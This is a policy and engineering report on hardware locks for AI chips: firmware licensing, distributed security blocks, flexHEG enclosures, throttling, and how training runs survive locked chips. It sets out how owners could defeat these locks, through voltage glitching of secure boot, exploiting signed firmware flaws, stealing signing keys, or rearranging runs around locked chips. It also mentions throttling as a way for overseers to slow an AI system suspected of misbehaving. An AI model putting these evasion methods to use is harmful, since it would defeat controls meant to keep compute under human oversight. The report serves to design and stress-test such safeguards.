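None of these measures can single out a large training run, because each describes one chip and a large run uses many. Suppose a regulator wants to keep a cluster of 100,000 chips below 10^25 operations a month and so gives each chip 10^20. At the speed assumed above, a chip would use that up in less than three days and sit idle for the rest of the month, even if it had only been answering customers' questions. A university with 100 chips would face the same limit per chip, although its machines would need about eight years at full speed, with no limit, to reach 10^25. A looser limit would allow the large cluster to exceed 10^25 operations a month. Developers could also split a large run into pieces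 that each stay under the limit, as Al Ramiah and colleagues warn.

Traffic between chips is a better clue to training, since chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. But O'Gara and colleagues, in a list adapted from the RAND report, count heavy traffic as a sign of both distributed training and distributed inference (running a finished model across several chips). A license that metered traffic would therefore also catch many companies that only serve models to customers.

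The chips would have to keep a shared record of a training run to measure all of it. Al Ramiah and colleagues quote a method for this from earlier work by Petrie's group, which would seal a second processor in with each accelerator. That processor would issue a receipt with every intermediate result, stating how many operations had gone into the result. The next chip would add its own work and pass on a new receipt. The processors could follow the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add up all the operations behind the final model, counting shared work only once. That total would show whether the run needed a license.

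This requires far more than a firmware update, and it also has gaps. Petrie and colleagues concede that a developer might train several models separately and combine them into a larger system, or take a model off the monitored chips and continue training it elsewhere. They think regulators could address much of this by setting the thresholds cautiously. Clock cycles are probably the right choice for a lock that has to run on chips already in data centers, but such a lock can only turn a company's chips on or off.

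### Has anyone built one?

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment a year at best. Those deadlines have long passed. He based the estimate on a comparison with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. He thought licensing would probably be simpler because the firmware wouldn't have to recognize what kind of work the chip was doing. He also warned that the estimate was uncertain because the details of the chips aren't public.

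No working prototype has appeared in public. Ansari's April 2026 review classes both on-chip metering and built-in off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and cites an earlier assessment that also found none. Ansari relied on public documents, so a chip company could have a private version. Outsiders can't easily build their own, because an H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A researcher could write the license check in an afternoon but couldn't test it on an H100.

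The closest product on the market was Intel On Demand. TweakTown describes two versions, one that charged a single fee to activate a feature and one that metered the customer's use. Intel has since dropped it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*, the company archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website.

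## Building the off-switch into the silicon

A firmware lock depends on a single check, in which secure boot accepts or rejects the firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the most common physical attack on this check. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage exactly when the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, this can cause an error that lets the altered firmware pass. The chip then runs without the license check, and all its computing power is available. Designers can make such voltage glitches harder by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results, but the attacker still has to defeat only the secure boot check.

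Petrie's 2025 design moves the license check out of the firmware and into thousands of separate circuits across the chip. Altering the firmware would no longer help an attacker, because the firmware doesn't control these circuits. Petrie notes that in computer security an attacker normally has to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attempt. With this design, the attacker would have to defeat every one of the circuits.

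### Inside a security block

Each of these circuits is a security block. In the main version, a block contains:

- a random number generator, which produces a nonce for each license request
- the licensing authority's public key, which the factory builds into the wiring
- a circuit that uses the key to check signatures
- a counter that holds the block's usage allowance
- the circuitry for one function that the chip can't work without

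When the power comes on, every block's allowance is zero, so the chip can't compute. A small processor on the chip collects a nonce from each block, and the owner sends these to the authority. The processor later delivers each block its own license. A block with a valid license adds the licensed amount to its allowance, subtracts one for every operation it performs and stops at zero.

Because a security block counts operations rather than clock cycles, an idle chip keeps its allowance. However, blocks in busy parts of the chip would run out sooner, so the authority would have to account for the busiest blocks when setting the licensed amount.

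Petrie leaves chip designers free to choose what each block controls. One block might perform additions. Another might be a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Designers could put the blocks where signals arrive early, so that the extra circuitry doesn't slow the chip. They could also place a block's security transistors beside the ones that do the useful work. Anyone who tried to cut out the lock would then risk destroying the adder or switch.

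The public key is part of the wiring, so nobody can replace it with their own, but the vendor can't change it either. A design flaw in the security block also lasts for the life of the chip, whereas a vendor can fix a faulty firmware lock with an update.

### How much room the blocks need

The signature checker is by far the largest part of a block. A compact one needs about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate makes 36,000 transistors. The random number generator can have as few as 70. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block and compares 10,000 blocks with an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

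40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

This is a share of the transistors, and it equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are packed as tightly as the rest of the chip.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a small circuit against voltage glitches, or against attackers who measure its power use, takes extra space, power and design effort. But even if these protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would need only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Fitting the blocks into the layout may be harder. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of them could complicate the physical design, although chip companies routinely add ready-made circuits from other firms.

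The number of messages also grows with the number of blocks. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes per renewal. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes is closer to what 1,000 blocks would need, a block count the paper uses in another calculation. At 10,000 blocks per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes of nonces at every renewal. Because nonces are meant to look random, an inspector couldn't easily tell them from encrypted secrets.

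The authority would have to sign a billion licenses for that cluster at each renewal, compared with 100,000 under the firmware design. If the chips renewed daily, it would sign about 11,600 licenses per second. Computers can do this, but the signing key would be in constant use and harder to keep locked away. Fewer blocks would ease both problems but provide somewhat less security.

### Why breaking one block isn't enough

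Suppose an attacker has a technique that frees a block without damaging the chip 99.9 percent of the time. The chance of freeing 5,000 blocks in a row is 0.999^5,000, or less than 1 percent, and the chance of freeing all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. The attacker would have to start again on the next chip.

How many blocks an attacker must defeat depends on the layout. Petrie says every block in one place and the majority in another. Vendors already sell accelerators with faulty units switched off, so a chip can work with some areas disabled. An attacker might free one region and run everything there, or find a path through the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

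Honest owners need every block to work, so even rare failures matter. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips would have at least one failed block, or about 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie expects vendors to control this risk as they do for other components.

Having many blocks helps only against attacks that work on one block at a time. Ten thousand copies of the same circuit have the same flaws, so an attacker who learned to forge the authority's signature could unlock them all at once. Petrie therefore proposes putting several designs on each chip, so that breaking one would leave the others locked.

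Some blocks would have no random number generator, since it is hard to verify that one is truly random. They would build each nonce from the block's permanent ID and a count of the licenses it has used. Other blocks would share a secret key with the authority instead of using public-key signatures, which future quantum computers may be able to forge. This gives up the advantage of having no secrets on the chip. Each of these blocks would need its own key, so that an attacker who extracted one key could unlock only that block.

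The simplest version uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. The nonce picks out 50 of the bits, and a valid license has to list them correctly. Over five years, monthly renewals and some restarts would require about 100 licenses, which would show the owner at most half of the secret. The owner would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the rest. Petrie calculates that this would take 2^25 guesses, or roughly a year if the block allowed one guess per second. But if the block issued a new nonce after every wrong guess, some requests would happen to contain mostly known bits. The chance of success would then average 0.75^50 per guess, about 1 in 1.8 million, and guessing at the same rate would take only a few weeks.

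### A guard processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a second processor alongside each accelerator in a design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). This guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's activity and can block it, while a secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering.

In the most robust version, the guarantee processor controls the only path for data and instructions into and out of the accelerator. The design can then treat the accelerator as a black box and doesn't rely on the vendor's firmware being trustworthy. The guarantee processor also encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure, so the owner can't read or alter the data on its way to another chip.

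The guarantee processor could work as a dead-man's switch by blocking the accelerator whenever there is no current license. Petrie and Aarne propose that each license specify the oldest version of the guarantee processor's own firmware that may still run. An owner who refused an update would lose use of the chip at the next renewal.

FlexHEG could also control which chips work together. Data between enclosures is encrypted, so the guarantee processors must exchange keys before their accelerators can form a cluster. In one version of the protocol, each processor sends an outside authority a list of the chips it would send data to, and the authority replies with an approval and those chips' public keys. If the authority refused, the chips couldn't train a large model together. Basic security blocks can only turn individual chips on or off, though Petrie suggests that later versions might approve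 specific models or workloads.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which may be enough if they visit regularly and the owner fears being caught. Smuggled chips won't be inspected, so their kill switch needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip when someone breaks in. For example, a fine mesh of conductors could surround the hardware, with sensors to detect any change in the mesh's electrical properties. The sensors would need a battery so that an attacker couldn't disable them by unplugging the machine. If they detected a break-in, they could erase the chip's secret keys, send a destructive surge of voltage through it or blow microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne also mention nanothermite, which would burn the critical parts of the chip.

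Data center conditions make such an enclosure difficult to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Technicians also need to repair broken equipment, but for security nobody should open the enclosure after the manufacturer seals it. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to adapt to existing equipment, but it would contain more parts that could fail, and a single break-in would expose many chips.

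Encryption also uses computing power, which Petrie and Aarne estimate at about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes per second with nearby GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Encrypting all of it would take 900 × 10^9 × 75 = 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, or about 3 percent of the chip's peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15. If the chip's main memory were outside the enclosure, encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 percent. Encrypting only the slower link to the rest of the data center would take about 0.5 percent. Specialized circuits could do this work without using the accelerator's computing power, but they would still need space and electricity. These figures leave out any delay from passing all the data through the guarantee processor, which Ansari describes as an open engineering question.

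A separate company could avoid redesigning the accelerator by building the guarantee processor into the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most promising option for outside developers. An attacker could separate the card from the accelerator more easily than a circuit on the same chip, so the design's security would depend heavily on the enclosure.

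### Using the counters already on the chip

The cheapest option is to add a limit to the performance counters that vendors already build in. According to Ansari, the H100's counters track calculations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. RAND proposes adding circuitry to cap these counts according to the chip's license. But firmware can access the counters, so anyone who got past the firmware's protections could probably defeat the limit too.

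| | Security blocks | FlexHEG | Existing counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against physical attack | Potentially high, but untested | Depends on the enclosure; untested | Low |
| Performance cost | Probably small; no measurements | Encryption equal to about 0.5 to 11 percent of an H100's computing power, plus an unknown delay | Probably very small |
| Changes to the chip | A new chip design | A new design, or an added processor and enclosure | Firmware and some added circuitry |
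| Main point of failure | A flaw common to all the blocks | The guarantee processor or the enclosure | The firmware |
| What it can control | Each chip, on or off | Single chips, clusters and types of work | How much each chip does |

Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where companies cooperate, and flexHEG for international agreements. Ansari leaves out security blocks, criticizing them for being spread across the chip without a protective boundary. They may still be the best choice against smuggling, because an authority only needs to turn stolen chips off, and security blocks can do that without a battery, a sealed box or any knowledge of what the chip is computing. A vendor could also put a chip with security blocks inside a secure enclosure.

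### How close these designs are to production

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates each mechanism on a four-step scale based on technology readiness levels, a standard nine-point measure of how mature a technology is:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (levels 7–9) | Working prototypes or products exist | Export controls, physical inspections, cloud companies cutting off customers |
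| Near-term (levels 4–6) | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software that verifies a chip's location |
| Requires R&D (levels 2–3) | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Built-in off-switches, flexHEG, on-chip metering |
| Speculative (level 1) | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

Ansari rates remote disablement in general as a research problem technically but speculative politically, because of concerns about sovereignty. Both ratings are Ansari's own judgment. At the time of the review, nobody was known to have manufactured security blocks or a full flexHEG system, or to have tested either against physical attacks.

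Small teams have started work on some of the parts, mostly with philanthropic money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants. The largest recipients were Earendil, with $1.34 million for two projects, and Amodo Design, with $1.23 million. TamperSec, a startup, was to receive $461,000. In a job advertisement, jonathan h writes that TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware, partly to stop attackers from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip.

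Longview Philanthropy offered a further $2 million to $10 million in its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. It asked for prototypes of license locks, preferably ones that work on current Nvidia hardware, and for enclosures that fit existing GPUs. It also considered seed funding for a dedicated organization that would produce a working flexHEG within two to three years. Petrie and Aarne estimated that developing a full system outside the chip companies would cost $10 million to $100 million, so the 2024 grants covered less than half of the lowest estimate.

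These efforts have produced a few early results. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. A speaker at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference presented work on using commercially available products to make a GPU destroy itself. A project in the PL Network directory reports that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware, but the listing gives no test results.

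University researchers have studied what a lock might do to a chip once its permission to run expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a simulated A100 with added circuits that slow it down by restricting its memory system. The circuits would be tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements called flip-flops. The paper doesn't include a design for a license check, but it cites Petrie's security blocks as one way to verify commands to the circuits.

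Chip vendors have focused on protecting their customers' data. VentureBeat describes work by Nvidia and AMD on hardware encryption and attestation that might eventually cover thousands of servers. FlexHEG could use the same encrypted connections, but the vendors' systems don't let an outside authority withhold permission to compute. Neither company has announced plans for security blocks.

A vendor that decided to build one of these locks would need years to get it into most of the important chips. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for development and about four years for wide deployment, which Ansari adds together to get five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for training the most advanced models. Their total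 is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work, and longer if sales of new chips slow down. AI tools may shorten the design stage, but they will do less to speed up manufacturing or the replacement of old chips.

Based on CNAS's figures, a vendor that started in December 2026 would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that governments may have less power to require such a lock by then. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can now make the most advanced processors, so rules that bind a few companies could cover nearly all new chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage erodes by about 2032, as other countries build their own factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036.

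## What happens to a training run when chips stop

A firmware lock acts on one chip, but a large training run depends on all of its chips at once. Most large runs use synchronous training, in which each accelerator works on its share of the model and the training data. At the end of every step, the chips exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model, and they all finish the adjustment before the next step begins. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which a step takes about 20 seconds.

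If one chip halts, the others wait for numbers that never arrive. The operator then has to replace the chip or clear the fault, and restart the whole job from the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and its place in the training data. The run loses any work done since that checkpoint.

### How often runs already stop

Training runs often stop even without a kill switch. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to its 2024 report.

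Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the newest detailed figures. The company trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs and had to restart 103 times in 20.2 days, about five times a day. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, and the cluster then took another 34 minutes to regain 90 percent of its normal speed. Reflection AI estimates that a typical restart lost about an hour in total. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before recovering its speed. Only 77 percent of the run's total time went into steps that counted toward the final model, though a set of fixes raised that to 92.3 percent for the last fifth of the steps.

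Larger clusters stop more often. On about 32,000 GPUs, Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes. A full restart at that size takes about 10 minutes, which leaves about 8 of every 18 minutes for training.

### What false locks would add

A faulty lock would be one more cause of interruptions. If each chip wrongly locks with probability *p* on a given day, a run on *N* chips will suffer about *N × p* wrongful stops a day. For 100,000 chips and a probability of one in a million:

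100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 stops a day, or one every ten days

A 90-day run would have about nine false locks, which would hardly matter compared with 80 other failures a day. If the run lost an hour to each, as at Reflection AI, it would lose 0.4 percent of its time.

At one in 10,000, however, the cluster would have ten false locks a day, and at one in 1,000 it would have 100, more than the failures from all other causes combined. Parts that seem reliable individually can fail often in such numbers. *MCCL* (2026), which describes software for communication between accelerators, cites an estimate that if each network link fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

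Nobody has published a measured value of *p*, because nobody has publicly demonstrated a working lock. One in a million may be optimistic for some designs. For example, if faulty security blocks disabled 1 percent of the cluster's chips over five years, the cluster would lose a chip every two days. If faults occur when a chip renews its license, daily renewals will cause seven times as many faults as weekly ones.

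Spare machines shorten each interruption. Salpekar and colleagues found that getting a replacement from Meta's general pool could take up to five minutes, and that keeping a few GPUs on standby greatly reduced the wait. Reflection AI trains on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and runs interruptible, lower-priority work on the other eight. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a way to swap in a new machine without restarting the whole job, so the run repeats at most the interrupted step.

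A wrongly locked chip may not need replacing. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that require a repair or reset from those after which training can resume on the same hardware. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. A lost license would be this kind of failure, since the chip would work again once a new license arrived, but a broken security block would require a new chip.

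The spares also need valid licenses. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a similar problem on a cluster of 63 servers, running a training job that needed 60. Nobody renewed the GPU licenses after a hardware replacement, so the affected servers couldn't rejoin the pool of available machines, and automatic restarts failed for hours. These licenses controlled access to the pool and did not lock the chips themselves. The operators fixed this by switching to floating licenses, which aren't tied to one machine. A kill switch couldn't use that solution, because a license that worked on any chip would also work on a smuggled one.

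Early renewal would prevent some false locks, since a chip with a license in reserve can keep running through a lost message or a short outage. The operator can also see which chips have no license waiting and replace them just after a checkpoint, when little work would be lost. But early renewal doesn't help if the lock itself malfunctions, and it helps with a mistaken refusal only if the authority corrects the mistake before the chip's license runs out.

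The formula also treats each false lock as a separate event. A bug in a firmware update could lock thousands of chips at once, including any spares with the same firmware.

### Refusing licenses to part of a cluster

One halted chip can stall a synchronous run. An authority could therefore stop the run by refusing just a few licenses, but only until the developer rearranged the job on the remaining chips.

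Salpekar and colleagues at Meta tested a very similar situation. They divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model, and then shut down one group. The others stalled for about three minutes and then continued at the same speed per chip, so the cluster kept eleven-twelfths of its capacity. They calculate that, with a failure every 18 minutes, this method would raise productive training time from 44 to 80 percent. They developed it to cope with broken hardware, but it would work just as well for locked chips.

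The missing chips don't seem to make the finished model worse. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three groups at a time for long stretches. The harshest test was an 11,000-step run with two outages of 4,000 steps each. Training fluctuated more, but the final results were about the same as in an uninterrupted run.

An authority could cause more disruption by scattering the chips it locks. Suppose it locked a random 1 percent of Meta's 98,304 GPUs. Each of the 12 groups would contain about 82 locked chips, so all of them would stop. But if each server holds eight GPUs, about 92 percent of the servers would have no locked chips (0.99^8 ≈ 0.92). Those servers could form 11 complete groups, so the run would again lose only a twelfth of its speed.

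Developers are also getting better at changing the number of chips in a run while it is under way. *LiveR* (2026) describes a test on 32 GPUs in which the number of chips in a training job changed 47 times in 24 hours. The pauses added up to 7 minutes, compared with more than 130 minutes under Megatron, a widely used training system. Reflection AI used five different arrangements of chips during a later stage of Beam's training without losing the run's progress.

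After the developer rearranges the job, its speed depends mainly on how many chips are left. The table shows how losing chips would affect a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, assuming that speed falls in proportion to the number of chips. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| Share of chips locked | Chips left | Time to do the 90-day run | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
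| None | 100,000 | 90 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 90,000 | 100 days | 3 days |
| 50% | 50,000 | 180 days | 6 days |
| 90% | 10,000 | 2.5 years | 29 days |
| 99% | 1,000 | 25 years | 290 days |

Locking half the cluster would only double the length of the run. To keep a determined developer below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for most of a year, the authority would have to lock about 99 percent of the chips. A few thousand chips are enough to train a large model. Reflection AI completed the main stage of training Beam, which has 501 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), in less than 22 days on 6,144 GPUs. Those GPUs sustained about the same speed as the chips in the table.

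A partial refusal might still be useful as a penalty, because it delays the developer and the authority can still escalate. It will probably become less effective at stopping a run, though. Developers already want their runs to survive hardware failures, and every improvement in fault tolerance also helps them train around locked chips.

Even a complete shutdown doesn't destroy the model. The last checkpoint is an ordinary set of files, and the developer can resume training from it on any unlocked cluster that is large enough.

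### Slowing chips down instead of stopping them

Unlicensed chips would stop altogether under CNAS's proposal but would run at 1 percent of their normal performance under RAND's. At 1 percent, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about as much computing power as 1,000 chips at full speed and would need about 290 days to perform 10^25 operations.

Throttling even a few chips slows an entire synchronous run, because the other chips have to wait for the slowest one. If one chip fell to 1 percent of its speed, a 20-second step could take more than half an hour. The operator would notice quickly. Meta's system, for example, treats a chip as failed if it doesn't respond within 60 seconds.

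A milder slowdown is harder to detect. A chip at half speed might stretch each step to 40 seconds without triggering Meta's time limit, and it could hold back the whole cluster. Lablup found that slow machines don't always produce an error code, and its operators noticed the slowdowns only by comparing the speeds of different training sessions. A false lock may therefore do an honest operator less harm if it halts a chip than if it slows the chip without warning. If the chip reported its license status, the operator wouldn't have to infer the lock from its speed.

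The July 2026 Princeton study by Ma and Forzani looked at how to throttle a chip by degrees, but for a different use than RAND had in mind. If overseers suspect that an AI system is misbehaving but aren't sure, they may hesitate to shut down a chip that other programs also depend on. Slowing the system would give them time to investigate.

Their simulated A100 has four memory controls. Three of them restrict the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, by reducing its size, delaying its responses or limiting how much data it can send. The fourth restricts access to the small, fast memory inside each core. The study measured the effect on the two stages of running a language model: prefill, when the model reads the user's prompt, and decode, when it writes the answer. At the strongest settings, performance fell by these amounts:

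| Control | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Less data from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to memory in the cores | 63% | 17% |

Prefill performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. An A100 running at 1.41 gigahertz completes 80,000 cycles in about 57 microseconds (the study's figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be an error).

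Ma and Forzani tested kernels, the core calculations of a program, for inference but not for training. Training, like prefill, multiplies large matrices, so the controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too, but by how much is unknown. They also assumed that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, so their study provides no evidence about how well the controls would resist an owner with the laboratory equipment to do so.

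Even if the 80 percent cut carried over to training, it would be too weak to enforce a ban. A cluster of 100,000 chips would keep the computing power of 20,000 and could perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

### Sparing inference, science and medicine

An authority can easily spare a hospital or laboratory that has its own chips by continuing to license them. Users of shared clusters are harder to spare, because a simple lock stops all work on a chip, not just training.

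Memory controls could spare some kinds of work. Ma and Forzani applied theirs to six other programs, including scientific and graphics software, and most slowed down far less than the language models did. The exception was a simulation program that relies heavily on the memory inside the cores. Switching off some of the cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. But these results show only that a chip can slow language models more than other software, so a hospital's language model for summarizing patient records would still slow down.

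Another approach is to leave the chips running and limit the links between them. Inference usually needs a small group of closely connected chips, while a large training run needs thousands. Ansari describes a proposal, first made in a US Commerce Department request for comment, to limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. RAND's version, Fixed Set, would also allow fast connections only among preselected chips. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes giving chipmakers a reason to build such limits. Burga would cut the number of AI chips that a company in certain countries can import each year without an export license from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s to 200. The higher number would still apply to chips with approved security features, which could include limited links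 or operating licenses.

By a rough calculation, limiting each chip to sending 1 gigabyte per second could make a training run take about two and a half times as long. Suppose each group of 64 chips holds a complete copy of a model with 500 billion parameters. If gradients take up two bytes per parameter, each chip handles about 16 gigabytes of them per step. It has to send roughly twice that amount, because the chips usually pass the gradients around once to add them up and again to share the totals. Reflection AI's network can carry 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so the exchange would take about 0.6 seconds. Under the limit it would take 31 seconds. If the rest of the step took 20 seconds, the whole step would go from about 21 seconds to 51.

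That is a serious delay, but it doesn't stop the run, and the developer could shorten it by exchanging gradients less often. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Large scientific simulations may also need fast links between many chips, so the limit could harm some of the work it was meant to spare. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent the most advanced training but allow such simulations.

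The line between training and inference is also becoming less useful, because training now involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful behavior more likely. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for this stage of Beam's training, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs running the model for every one that updated it, so about 80 percent or more were doing inference. A switch that spared all inference would have left most of that cluster running. Limits on links might not slow the inference chips much either, since they mainly send back text, though they also need regular copies of the updated model.

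A cruder method may work better. The authority could leave a small share of a cluster's chips fully licensed and let the owner decide how to use them. A thousand chips could keep some services running, but would take most of a year to perform 10^25 operations if the owner used them for training instead.

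## How well the lock would hold against its owner

Locking part of a cluster achieves nothing if the owner can unlock it again. The owner physically has the chips and can keep trying for as long as they are worth using. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts for a lock. An adversary here is anyone who tries to get around the lock, whether an ordinary company evading a regulation or a hostile state.

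Whether an owner needs to hide its tampering can matter as much as how much money it has. An open adversary no longer cares who knows, but a covert one cheats only if it expects to escape notice, so it can't easily hire a thousand engineers or ship truckloads of chips to a laboratory.

### Companies, secret projects and states

A company under domestic regulation has a lot to lose if it is caught tampering with its chips. Petrie and Aarne expect that it would tell only a few trusted employees, since each additional person might report it. If inspections were random, it would also have to use methods that are hard to detect, or tamper with only a few chips that it could plausibly report as lost. They give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to cheat emissions tests, so quite a few people can be involved in a secret before it comes out. Ansari expects companies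 to attack the firmware and the license checks and mostly leave the silicon alone. Secure boot and signed firmware could in principle counter these attacks, if vendors enforce them properly.

Petrie designed the security blocks described earlier for a stronger opponent. The main threat in Petrie's 2025 paper is a secret non-governmental project with about $1 billion and real hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips in bulk. The design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, which is a loose standard if the worry is a single training run. An owner who unlocked 9,000 chips would stay under that limit, but at the speed assumed in earlier sections, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 32 days.

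The hardest case is a state that openly sets out to unlock chips in its own buildings. Petrie treats resisting such a state as a more ambitious goal for the design, because the state may have helped make the chips and may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on a covert state effort and thousands on an open one. If the specialists found a reliable method, the state could use it on every accelerator it owned.

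### What it costs to unlock a chip

Some attacks work on every chip of a model once discovered, while others have to be repeated on each chip. Rohlf (2024), writing about the CNAS and RAND proposals, considers this difference the main test of a lock, and argues that a lock has long-term value only if attacks on it are expensive and get no cheaper per chip. If all the chips share a software flaw that disables the lock, exploiting the flaw on one more chip costs almost nothing. If the attacker has to extract a different secret from each chip with custom equipment, the total cost keeps rising with the number of chips.

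The table divides a hypothetical $1 billion budget for unlocking chips by different numbers of chips and compares the cost per chip with the price of an accelerator. The $40,000 accelerator price is a round figure for illustration, since prices vary by model and by deal.

| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip | Compared with a $40,000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $167,000 | 4.2 times the price |
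| 10,000 | $100,000 | 2.5 times the price |
| 25,000 | $40,000 | The same |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | A quarter of the price |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 2.5 percent of the price |

The bottom rows are realistic only if the billion dollars buys a general flaw. An attack that has to be repeated on each chip takes more laboratory time and ruins some of the chips. If it worked on one chip in four and destroyed the rest, the project would need 40,000 chips to get 10,000 working ones. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $1.6 billion. If each chip took a laboratory one day, ten laboratories would need 4,000 days, or about 11 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

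Nobody has built the lock, so these success rates and times are invented rather than measured. But they show why Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. A licensing authority should therefore worry most about general flaws that would defeat the lock on many chips at once.

The price of an accelerator is a fair benchmark for the cost of unlocking one if the buyer is a company that could lawfully buy and license chips, since it gains nothing by paying $100,000 to unlock a $40,000 chip. Ansari applies a similar test to companies and non-state groups, which is that breaking the lock should cost more than complying. But a smuggler's customer can't comply, because no authority would license the chips. That customer would compare the cost of unlocking with the cost of getting computing power in other ways, such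 as renting it abroad or buying less capable chips. A state that badly wanted a particular model might not mind paying $1 billion for 10,000 working chips, since the largest data centers already cost several billion.

A lock may still be worthwhile against such buyers if it only has to reduce their number. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, presents firmware locks as a supplement to export controls that would lower the expected number of working smuggled chips, without claiming they are perfectly secure. At $100,000 per chip, most smuggling would stop making commercial sense.

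### Where the lock could fail

The most dangerous weakness in a firmware lock would be a mistake in firmware that the vendor has already signed. Petrie's 2024 paper warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely, since secure boot would accept it and they could decline any later fix. Petrie and Aarne note that a company could buy information about a flaw instead of finding one itself, and might choose a flaw that it could pass off as an accident.

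To find such flaws first, Petrie suggests that outside researchers attack the design before release and that vendors pay bounties for any flaws they report, which would give vendors a financial reason to write careful firmware. The US government could also loosen export rules for a vendor if nobody found a serious flaw. CNAS proposed starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of existing AI chips. Rohlf is more pessimistic and expects a state to extract the firmware from the chip, study it for errors and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it.

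Stealing the authority's private key would defeat the lock just as broadly, since the thief could issue unlimited licenses. Petrie proposes keeping the authority's keys in tamper-resistant signing devices and requiring several regulators to approve each license, for example two out of three. Different batches of chips could also have different keys. If a million chips came in ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 of them. These measures would not protect the vendor's firmware key.

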